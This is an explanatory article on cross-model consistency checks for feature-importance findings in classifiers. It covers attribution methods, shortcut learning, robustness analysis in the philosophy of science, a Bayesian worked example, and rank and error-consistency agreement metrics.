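# Cross-model consistency checks: testing a feature finding with a second family of classifier

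## What is a cross-model consistency check?

In a cross-model consistency check, researchers repeat a feature analysis on a second classifier, built differently from the first, and compare the results. They run one when they have found that a classifier relies on some property of its inputs and want to know whether the finding holds beyond that model. Published versions range from seven-model comparisons to a few lines in an appendix.

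### Classifiers, families and features

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a set. For example, it might label a chest scan "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". It learns to do this from labeled examples. A feature is any property of the input that the model can use. In a table, it is usually a named column, such as age. In an image, it may be a shape or a texture, and inside a neural network, it may be a direction in the network's internal activity.

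A model family is a group of models that share a form or a way of learning (for language models, the members of one developer's series). A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, its usual form for classification, converts that sum into a probability. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts an input using a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. Random forests average the predictions of trees trained separately on random samples of the data, while boosting methods such as XGBoost add trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the network forms its own intermediate features.

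Families of classifier differ in what they learn easily. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, smoothed out irregularities in the training targets of tabular datasets, then trained both trees and networks on the result. The smoothing markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely changed the networks', which suggests that the networks had not been fitting the irregularities. A pattern that depends on a sharp threshold may therefore be clear in a forest but weaker in a network. Switching family need not reduce accuracy much. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained "foundation models" on 3,030 tabular datasets and found no dominant winner. They treat the foundation model TabPFN as a separate class because it learns so differently, but it is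 also a neural network, so the boundary between families is partly a matter of judgement.

A feature finding is a claim that a model relies on a given feature, or that the feature predicts the label. Using one term for both claims causes many problems, partly because of the methods used to produce the findings.

### How researchers arrive at a finding

Feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. SHAP, a widely used method, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a classifier gives the average applicant a 30% risk of default and one particular applicant 60%. If the applicant's income is revealed first, the estimate rises to 50%, and revealing the debts then raises it to 60%. In the opposite order, the debts raise it to 45% and income adds the rest. Income added 20 points in one order and 15 in the other,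 so its score is the average, 17.5. The debts score 12.5, and the two scores add up to the full 30-point gap. With more features, SHAP averages over all the orders or approximates that average. Researchers then average the absolute values of each feature's scores over many inputs to rank the features for the whole model.

A SHAP score depends on what we assume about features not yet revealed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One version of SHAP, which breaks the links between features, gave body mass index a score of zero. Another, which preserves those links, gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model did use. Readers who see body mass index reported as important under SHAP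 therefore need to know which version produced the score.

Permutation importance is a cruder method, in which the researcher shuffles one column, so that each person has somebody else's value, and measures how far the trained model's performance drops. The drop shows how much this model's performance depends on that column being intact.

Ablation removes the feature, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. It shows whether the feature carries information that the remaining features cannot replace. If two columns are near copies of each other, dropping either one barely reduces accuracy, because the retrained model can use the other. Both may therefore look unimportant even when the model needs one of them. Ablation also requires a new training run for every feature, and *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) describes that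 much computation as prohibitive.

A researcher can also change the input and see how the output changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. When the test images no longer followed that arrangement, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned location instead of shape. Of all these methods, this one gives the most direct evidence of what drives a model's output, provided that the change alters only the property in question.

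### Three claims in one sentence

"Age is an important feature" can mean that this model uses age, that age predicts the label in this dataset, or that age will predict the label elsewhere. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) complain that research on interpreting models often conflates auditing a model with using it to learn about the world.

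Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, built an artificial dataset with five features, two of which were nearly identical to each other and unrelated to the target. The target was a number, but the same logic applies to labels. A linear model trained on this data predicted almost perfectly, but it included the term 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂, which is close to zero as long as the two features match. Shuffling one of them breaks the match and sharply increases the error, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. The model did use both features, although they were no help in predicting the target. The same test on a random forest trained on the same data did not flag them, so a researcher who had run both would have had reason to doubt the linear result.

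A feature can also predict the label well in one dataset and nowhere else. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The token is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but fails on other data for the same task.

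A second model helps test some of these claims much more than others. Whether the first model uses age is a fact about that model alone, so a mismatch with the second is at most a hint that the original analysis went wrong. A second model helps most with the claim that age predicts the label in this dataset. If the information is really there, a different learner has a fair chance of finding it too, while quirks like the cancelling pair should not reappear. Even so, a second model is not always the easiest way to test that claim. For a single named column, as Ewald and colleagues point out, a statistical test of association with the target can address the question directly. Second models are more useful when the feature is a visual pattern or a combination that no column records.

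A second model trained on the same data provides little evidence about whether the feature will work elsewhere, because both models' training data contain the same metal tokens and different families often learn the same shortcut. A second model is more informative if it cannot learn the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network applies the same filters all over an image, which would have kept it from learning the location rule for stars and moons. Disagreement between that network and one that used location would have provided evidence of the shortcut, which agreement between two networks that both used location could not.

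### What gets compared

Most checks repeat the attribution on another model. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) applied SHAP to seven classifiers that detect shading on solar panels. One voltage measurement ranked first for four of them, third and fourth for two others, and fifth for logistic regression. Three of the four that ranked it first (a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost) are built from trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the model that ranked the voltage third gave first place to a difference between two voltages, which is nearly a rescaling of the same measurement. The SHAP scores were in log-odds for some models and probabilities for others, so only each feature's share of its model's total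 could be compared.

Scoring such a mixed result is a separate problem. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found that models agreed closely on the full ranking of 47 features but much less on the top five. Some researchers avoid the problem by merging the models' rankings. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combined SHAP scores from logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost into one consensus ranking. Merging produces a ranking whether or not the models agree, so it doesn't test whether they agree unless the paper also reports the separate rankings.

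A mismatch does not always reflect a difference between families. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a validation with 50 models on a standard breast cancer dataset, where two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time. The random seed of each training run determined which one ranked higher, with nearly even odds.

Another form of check builds inputs from the first model's finding and tests the second model on them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one trained network and blanked out the rest. The remaining pixels look like scattered dots to a person, but the network still classified 94.8% of these images correctly.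 Two networks of other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. A second copy of the original design, trained separately, scored only 25.8%, so the failure to transfer was not due to the difference in family.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only such pixel subsets, and these networks lost very little accuracy. This is compatible with the earlier result. Other trained networks did not respond to this network's pixel subsets, but the subsets did predict the dataset's labels, and a network trained only on them could learn to use them. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would have missed one of these findings and might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

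The remaining form looks for an internal feature in one neural network that responds to the same inputs as a feature in another. It works only for models with learned internal activity, which rules out a plain logistic regression or a forest. Single units are poor candidates for matching because one unit can respond to unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a case in which one unit of an image network responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

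### A swap in an appendix

Many everyday checks are less extensive than these. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) developed a method for finding subgroups of people for whom a feature matters far more or far less than in the dataset as a whole. They argue that such a gap can point to bias in how the data was produced. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which holds the backgrounds and criminal records of 6,172 American defendants. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. Their main experiments with SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, used a random forest.

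In an appendix, Chang and colleagues replaced the forest with logistic regression on default settings. The same features had the largest gaps, in the same order, with age first and the number of prior offences second. The sizes of the gaps changed more. Under SHAP, the gap for age fell from 0.4 with the forest to 0.21 with logistic regression, while the gap for priors rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Under LIME, the gap for age rose from 0.144 to 0.21. Chang and colleagues judged that the choice of model made no significant difference and kept the forest, but they conceded that the comparison was "not the most extensive study".

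They give no threshold for deciding whether a gap that nearly halves counts as "no difference." Different units might account for the drop, although their description suggests that both models were explained on the probability scale. Small numbers may also have contributed, since the forest's SHAP subgroup for age made up about 4% of the data, or roughly 50 people in the held-out fifth of the records.

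The swap to logistic regression could have ruled out the possibility that the gap for age came from the forest's form, such as a few splits that happened to isolate a small group of defendants. Logistic regression has a single weight for age, so it cannot isolate a group in this way. But Chen and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the version of SHAP that breaks the links between features reduces to the weight multiplied by the distance of a person's value from the average. On the log-odds scale, any subgroup of unusually young defendants will therefore show a large gap for age even if age works identically for everybody. Chang and colleagues allowed age to define their subgroups, and under LIME the subgroup they found for age was mainly young and non-Asian with both models. They acknowledge that correlation between a feature and the traits defining a subgroup can produce part of a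 gap.

The check in the appendix changed only the classifier and kept the same data, attribution methods and subgroup search procedure. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that explanations may reflect correlations in the data or artefacts of the explanation method, and changing the classifier addresses neither problem. The check may be enough for a tool meant to direct an analyst to groups worth a closer look, but it gives very little reason to believe that age plays a different role in those defendants' reoffending.

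## Why does agreement between different models count as evidence?

Scientists relied on agreement between different methods long before classifiers existed. Philosophers of science call this practice robustness analysis, and they call a result robust if several different methods all produce it. The reasoning is that different methods have different faults, so they will seldom produce the same wrong answer. It is hard to say how different the methods have to be, and in what respect.

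### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, starts from the problem that living systems are too complex to model faithfully, so every usable model contains assumptions its maker knows to be false. A result might follow from those assumptions and have nothing to do with the biology. Levins proposes treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he calls the result a robust theorem. He sums this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", the phrase that most later writers quote.

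Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live under a wide range of conditions. One of his models allows just two kinds of environment. Another allows a continuous range and fixes the total fitness that a population can spread across it. Both give broad niches when conditions vary over time. But both calculate which population would be best and assume that inheritance would let evolution reach it. Levins therefore added a third model without that assumption, which follows the rules of inheritance for one gene with two variants.

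Levins also describes two models whose agreement establishes very little because they share an unintended mathematical property. The first is the standard equation for population growth, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *x* is the size of the population, *r* its rate of increase and *K* the number that the environment can support. Biologists can derive from this equation that a higher *r* leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist had derived the same result from a quite different model, with many predator and prey species and no *K*. Levins found that both results arise because a high *r* makes an oversized population crash faster, as well as making a small one grow faster. Nobody had intended *r* to mean that, and it may not be true of real species. Even in the simple equation, adding a term −*px* for extra predation can reverse the result, because the population then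 settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*.

### What independence buys

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to any means of detecting, measuring or deriving something, and supported it with simple arithmetic. If each of *m* independent methods fails with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability *p*ᵐ. Three methods that each fail 20% of the time will all fail together only 0.8% of the time. Adding steps to a chain of reasoning instead makes failure more likely, because one bad step can ruin the chain. Ten steps with a 5% chance of error at each have about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes.

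Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of the three methods still fails one time in five, but half of those failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. The chance that all three fail together is then just over 10%, and adding a fourth or even a tenth method will hardly lower it. For classifiers trained on the same data, a shared shortcut can be such a cause. Researchers can measure how often two classifiers fail on the same inputs, and for real models the rate rarely matches what independence would predict.

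Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement that rests on a false presumption of independence. His case study is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Nearly all the mathematical models of group selection predicted that it would matter only in rare circumstances. The biologist Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that, under a wide range of conditions, it could overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade went back to twelve of the models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection on its own. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect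 on selection.

Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection and others sceptical, so a shared wish for one answer can't explain why their models agreed. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, above all the habit of thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals. Anyone who had multiplied the models' error rates would have been extremely confident of the wrong conclusion.

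### The objection from shared assumptions

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober object to the method itself. They argue that Levins's models can't be independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption. They accept that if we know one of the models is true, and every model implies a result, then the result is true. Modellers are hardly ever in that situation. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. Orzack and Sober also worry that robustness seems to offer a way to reach the truth without observation.

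In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answers that Orzack and Sober treat each model as simply true or false, when a useful model is partly both. Call the models' shared core *C* and their varying simplifications *V*₁, *V*₂, and so on. If *C* and *V*₁ together imply the result *R*, and so do *C* and *V*₂, then *C* implies *R* as long as at least one of those simplifications holds. If the list of simplifications covers every admissible possibility, *C* implies *R* on its own. No real list is that complete, but the wider its range, the better the reason to think that *R* comes from *C*. Observation enters when the modeller chooses the core and when someone tests its predictions. Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) also defends Levins, arguing that robust theorems have a degree of confirmation even without direct evidence for them.

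Levins's reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. Agreement gives a reason to think that the result depends on the core the models share, but it doesn't establish that the core is true. Levins acknowledges this when he says that strong support for a conclusion depends on confidence in the core.

With two classifiers, the model family varies, and the core is whatever the researcher left unchanged, which means the data, the labels and usually the attribution method. Scorzato (2024) notes in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that errors in the measurements and labels are the same for any models under consideration. When a forest and a neural network agree, the researcher therefore has reason to think that the finding follows from the dataset and the analysis, whichever of the two learners is used. Unlike Levins's core, which was a piece of biology that he either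 believed or wanted to test, this core can include artifacts in the data, such as the metal tokens on the scans given to a pneumonia classifier.

Training a second classifier on the same scans provides new information about the scans, even though it adds no new observations of patients. Nobody can tell by looking at thousands of scans which patterns a learner will pick up, so this information is enough to justify changing our minds about what the dataset contains.

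### Ruling out one rival at a time

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, rejects independence as the test of whether methods are diverse enough. He considers several probabilistic definitions of independence and finds that textbook cases of robustness satisfy none of them. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jittering in water. Brown tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, and saw the same movement every time.

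These experiments were nearly identical. If the way Brown suspended the grains had caused the motion in one, it would probably have caused it in the others, so their possible failures were not independent. Each new material still counted as evidence because it ruled out an explanation. Other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of the first plant's grains as the cause, and minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion had to come from within the liquid.

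On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support for a hypothesis if the hypothesis leads us to expect the method's result and some rival not yet ruled out leads us to expect its absence. How different the methods are overall doesn't matter. A researcher should therefore look for a second model that can test a specific rival explanation. One plain logistic regression may be enough to rule out that the finding is an accident of how decision trees split the data, but adding five more neural networks won't rule out a shortcut that every neural network learns.

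Schupbach also works out how much support the hypothesis gains. Let *H* be the favoured hypothesis, *H*′ the rival, *O* all other explanations, *E* the results so far and *R* the new result. If *H* makes *R* nearly certain and *H*′ makes it nearly impossible, then

P(*H* | *E*, *R*) / P(*H* | *E*) ≈ [P(*H*)P(*E* | *H*) + P(*H*′)P(*E* | *H*′) + P(*O*)P(*E* | *O*)] / [P(*H*)P(*E* | *H*) + P(*O*)P(*E*, *R* | *O*)]

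The term for the rival is in the numerator but not the denominator, so the ratio is greater than one and the probability of *H* goes up. That term is larger if the rival was more plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results better. Eliminating a far-fetched rival therefore barely raises the probability of *H*.

*H* and *H*′ can often both be true, although the formula assumes they cannot. For example, age may predict who will reoffend, and the attribution method may also exaggerate its importance. Schupbach still treats the two hypotheses as competitors because, once we accept one as the explanation of the earlier results, those results give us no further reason to believe the other. Ruling out *H*′ then lets the earlier results count fully in favour of *H*. He finds that this typically raises the probability of *H*, though the amount depends on the case.

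### A worked example

Suppose an analysis of one classifier indicates that a feature matters, and the researcher is considering three explanations. The feature may be real, meaning that it predicts the label in this data and will also do so in other data. The finding may be an artefact of the first model, like the pair of cancelling columns in the linear model described earlier. Or the feature may be a shortcut that other models can learn too. The researcher gives these explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

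The researcher then trains a model from another family on the same data. The second model has a 0.9 chance of reporting the feature if it is real, and the same chance if it is a shared shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label in this dataset just as a real feature does. If the first report was an artefact, the chance is 0.2, because the second model could independently produce the same error.

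The second model detects the feature. To apply Bayes' theorem, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance of this result, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.69.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of agreement | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature is real | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Artefact of the first model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
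| Shared shortcut | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Agreement nearly rules out the artefact, but the real feature is still 2.5 times as likely as the shortcut, just as it was before the check. The probability of a shortcut rises from 0.20 to 0.26, because the probability lost by the artefact is divided between the other two explanations in proportion. These numbers are invented, but whatever the researcher believed at the start, two explanations that predict agreement equally well keep the same ratio.

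Which rows of the table count depends on the claim. The claim that the feature predicts the label in this dataset is true in the first and third rows, and its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.91. The claim that the feature will also work elsewhere is true only in the first row, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

Adding more models of the same sort helps very little. If a third model with the same chances, and with mistakes independent of the second's, also agreed, the probabilities of the three explanations would become 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28. However many such models agree, the probability that the feature is real cannot exceed 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Schupbach's formula gives the same figure for a check that eliminates the artefact completely.

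Suppose that the second model cannot use the shortcut, perhaps because its design or inputs exclude it. (Finding such a model is a separate problem.) If the feature is a shortcut, this model will report it only by mistake, so the chance of agreement in the third row falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The products become 0.45, 0.06 and 0.04, and after agreement the probabilities are 0.82 for a real feature, 0.11 for an artefact and 0.07 for a shortcut. The real feature is now about 11 times as likely as the shortcut. The artefact's probability rises slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11, because the shortcut's has fallen. If the restriction also makes the second model worse at detecting the real feature, lowering the 0.9 in the first row to 0.6, the real feature is only 7.5 times as likely as the shortcut.

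Disagreement is also informative, but what it shows depends on the second model. If that model can use the shortcut and does not reproduce the finding, the probability of an artefact rises to 0.77, making it clearly the most likely explanation. If the model cannot use the shortcut and does not reproduce the finding, the probabilities are 0.53 for an artefact and 0.36 for the shortcut, so something is probably wrong, but the researcher cannot tell which is responsible.

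The real feature still has a probability of 0.16 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Wimsatt gives an example of how something real can fail a test of agreement. Engineers sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, so that random noise averaged out and whatever stayed in place grew clearer. The moon Deimos was in a different place in each image, so the procedure erased it as noise. The scientists recovered it because they already knew it was there and could adjust the program. A sharp threshold that a forest fits easily but a neural network smooths over could similarly disappear from a consensus between models.

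### When every method gives the same wrong answer

Schuster and Boge apply robustness to explanations of deep neural networks, but they vary the explanation method, whereas a cross-model check varies the model. Under their criterion of explanatory robustness, different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same network and different explanations of different networks. The first requirement is written *d*(*X*(*f*), φ(*X̂*(*f*))) < ε, where *X*(*f*) and *X̂*(*f*) are two methods' explanations of a network *f*, φ converts the second explanation into the form of the first, *d* measures the distance between them, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The conversion is needed because a list of SHAP scores, for example, can't be compared directly with a heat map drawn over an image.

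Schuster and Boge concede that agreement between explanation methods is not enough. The correct explanation is usually unknown, so the methods can't be checked against it, and they may all agree on a wrong one. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to first meet a condition on its own, which they call explanation method robustness. The method should give similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones.

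The second half of that requirement rules out empty agreement. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a network's output. For most of the map types tested, trained networks produced maps that closely resembled those of untrained networks with random weights. Such maps reveal very little about what a network has learned, so a researcher who compared them across two trained networks could have found close agreement and learned almost nothing about either network.

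Schuster and Boge expect a good method to explain a convolutional network differently from a transformer, the design behind most language models. This is in some tension with a cross-model check, which counts it in a finding's favour when two unlike models yield the same one. But two explanations can differ in most respects and still share an important feature. Schuster and Boge also suggest measuring the distance between models mainly by their outputs, so two classifiers that nearly always give the same answers would count as similar. It is still reasonable to require, before any check, that the attribution method be able to give different answers for different models.

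An explanation can meet both criteria and still be wrong, and Schuster and Boge leave it to future experiments to find out how closely meeting the criteria correlates with being correct. The worked example can show the effect of failing them. Suppose that the artefact comes from the attribution method rather than the first model, and that the method reports the feature for almost any classifier. The chance of agreement in the second row is then 0.9 instead of 0.2, the same as in the other two rows. The second model's agreement therefore leaves the probabilities of the three explanations unchanged at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

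## How is agreement about features measured?

In the worked example above, the feature either appeared in the second model's results or did not. Real analyses give every feature some importance, so researchers have to decide how similar two sets of scores must be to count as agreement. Most researchers compare only the order of the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 24 said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. Values from different models often aren't comparable either, as with the solar-panel classifiers.

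### Two rankings of five features

Suppose two classifiers predict who will reoffend. Ranked by importance, Model A's features are priors, age, charge, juvenile record, and sex. Model B's are age, priors, sex, charge, and juvenile record.

Spearman's rank correlation depends on how far each feature moves between the two lists. If *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features, then, without ties,

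ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. In this example, sex differs by two places between the two rankings, and the other four features differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of features instead. Five features make ten pairs, and the models order seven of them the same way. The three they order differently are priors and age, charge and sex, and juvenile record and sex. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Tau is often smaller than the Spearman correlation for the same two lists, so a tau from one paper isn't directly comparable to a Spearman correlation from another.

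Both scores give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, although most readers care only about the top. Top-*k* Jaccard similarity ignores everything below rank *k*. It divides the number of features in both top-*k* sets by the number in either. The top three features are priors, age and charge for model A, and age, priors and sex for model B. The models share two of the four features, so the score is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues divide by *k* instead and call the result feature agreement, which is 2/3 here.

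The Jaccard score depends heavily on *k*. In this example it is 0 for *k* = 1, because the top feature differs, then 1 for *k* = 2, 0.5 for *k* = 3 and 0.6 for *k* = 4. A researcher who chose *k* after seeing the rankings could report no agreement or perfect agreement. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) also uses average overlap, which averages the shared fraction at every depth from 1 to *k*. For the top three, that is (0 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56.

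None of these scores measures direction. Suppose a defendant's long list of priors raises the predicted risk in both models, but the defendant's age raises it in model A and lowers it in model B. Sign agreement is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Only priors qualifies here, so the score for the top three is 1/3. Researchers have to compute sign agreement from signed scores, because averaging absolute values removes the direction. Of the 25 data scientists, 19 considered opposite signs a disagreement, and one described a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

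### What chance produces

A rank correlation of 0.6 between two lists of five features is weak evidence of agreement, because 21 of the 120 possible orders correlate at 0.6 or more with any given list.

| Score | Models A and B | Random orders that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.6 | 17.5% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.4 | 24% |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.5 | 70% |

The Jaccard score is almost useless here, since any two sets of three drawn from five features must share at least one. Krishna and colleagues had the same problem when they compared attribution methods on a version of the COMPAS data with seven features. They used the top five features, and any two sets of five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore could not fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71. They found that feature agreement was slightly higher than most of their other measures, as we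 should expect even from methods with nothing in common.

An average can also hide which features the models agree on. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models from five families to predict the diameter of polymer fibres from four machine settings. The models predict a number rather than a class, but the ranking scores work in the same way. Every model ranked the concentration of the polymer solution first. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues call moderate overall agreement. But if the models put concentration first and ordered the other three settings at random, the average would be 0.6, so the agreement came entirely from the top feature. Random ordering of the other three would also produce their score for agreement on the top three, 0.778. Their conclusion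 that only concentration is fully robust is well supported, but the average correlation does not add to that support.

When the feature list is long, the correlation between full rankings can overstate how well models agree about the most important features. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the correlations between models' full rankings ran from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average top-5 Jaccard was 0.44. Most of the 47 features barely matter to any model, and agreement about those features pushes the correlation up. The average Jaccard was still far above the roughly 0.06 expected from random top fives. The fifteen individual pairs of models ranged from 0.11, which means one shared feature, to 1.00.

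Counting the possible orders of the features gives the agreement expected by chance between unrelated lists. It doesn't account for an attribution method that favours the same features whatever the data. Checking for that requires a null control on shuffled data.

### Failing on the same inputs

Researchers can also compare two classifiers without an attribution method, by looking at which inputs each gets right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a score called error consistency to compare image networks with each other and with people on this basis. They reasoned that two classifiers that work the same way should struggle with the same inputs. Low consistency is therefore evidence against a shared strategy, but high consistency doesn't establish one, since two classifiers can fail on the same input for different reasons.

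The simplest measure of agreement is the share of inputs that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, but this share is high for any two accurate classifiers, however they work, because both are nearly always right. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, they agree on a share *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of the inputs. That is 0.52 for two classifiers with 60% accuracy and 0.905 for two with 95%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, concludes that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

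Error consistency removes the expected part with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two classifiers each get 800 of 1,000 inputs right. They are both right on 720 and both wrong on 120, so they agree on 84%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy and independent errors would agree more often, on 90.5% of inputs, but have a κ of zero.

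Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by supposing that one classifier copies the other's answer on some share of the inputs and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.5 would correspond to copying on half the inputs.

If two classifiers differ in accuracy, their kappa cannot reach 1. Classifiers with 95% and 70% accuracy can agree on at most 75% of inputs, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.22. If one classifier makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other's accuracy. A low kappa between a strong network and a weak logistic regression may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy.

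Estimates of kappa are also noisy, and Klein and colleagues note that several earlier papers gave no confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues estimate intervals by bootstrapping. They draw the same number of inputs at random with replacement, recalculate kappa, and repeat this many times. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. They recommend at least 1,000 inputs and accuracies of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

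They then reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image networks with people. The reanalysis still supported the main finding that people's errors resemble other people's more than networks' errors do. The ranking of the networks was less certain because every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten networks on error consistency could have been second best.

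Researchers can correct for chance in different ways, and the choice can affect their conclusions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) applies kappa to the labels that four language-model systems gave to company filings, without checking which labels were correct. Changing the study's rule about document scope brought the shares of the two labels closer to half and half. Kappa then rose for all six pairs of systems, while Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected score, fell for all six. The changes were small, at most 0.016, but a researcher who reported only one score could have concluded that agreement had improved or that it had declined, depending on the score.

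The choice of test inputs can matter much more. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of one image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually changing one thing at a time. Kappa was about 0.7 whatever they changed. A different architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware's calculations. They then compared 11 very different networks and found that all of them, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the test images and wrong on another 11.5%. Mislabelled images explained little of this. When they removed these easy and hard images, kappa dropped sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. The high agreement had come mostly from these images and had hidden real differences between the networks.

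Some of that drop probably came from how the images were selected, because the networks' own answers determined which ones to remove. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agreed would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that any two of their networks could still have agreed on the remaining images, but selecting the images with a separate set of networks would have been a cleaner test. The percentages would also be different for networks more accurate than those of the time. The freight rankings have the same underlying problem with features that no model uses.

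### How well a model family agrees with itself

An agreement score between two families of classifier means very little without a within-family baseline, which is the score between two models of the same family trained with different seeds. Retraining alone can reorder features, as it did with the two tumour measurements described earlier. Suppose that a forest and a neural network score 0.6 on some measure of agreement. If two forests trained with different seeds also score 0.6, switching family made no detectable difference. If the two forests score 0.95, switching family made a large difference.

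To get the baseline, the researcher trains each family several times, varying the seed or the data sample, and scores every pair of runs within the family. The freight study did this with 20 runs, or 190 pairs, per model. The average top-5 Jaccard was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for the baseline neural network, whose leading features were unstable even within its own family.

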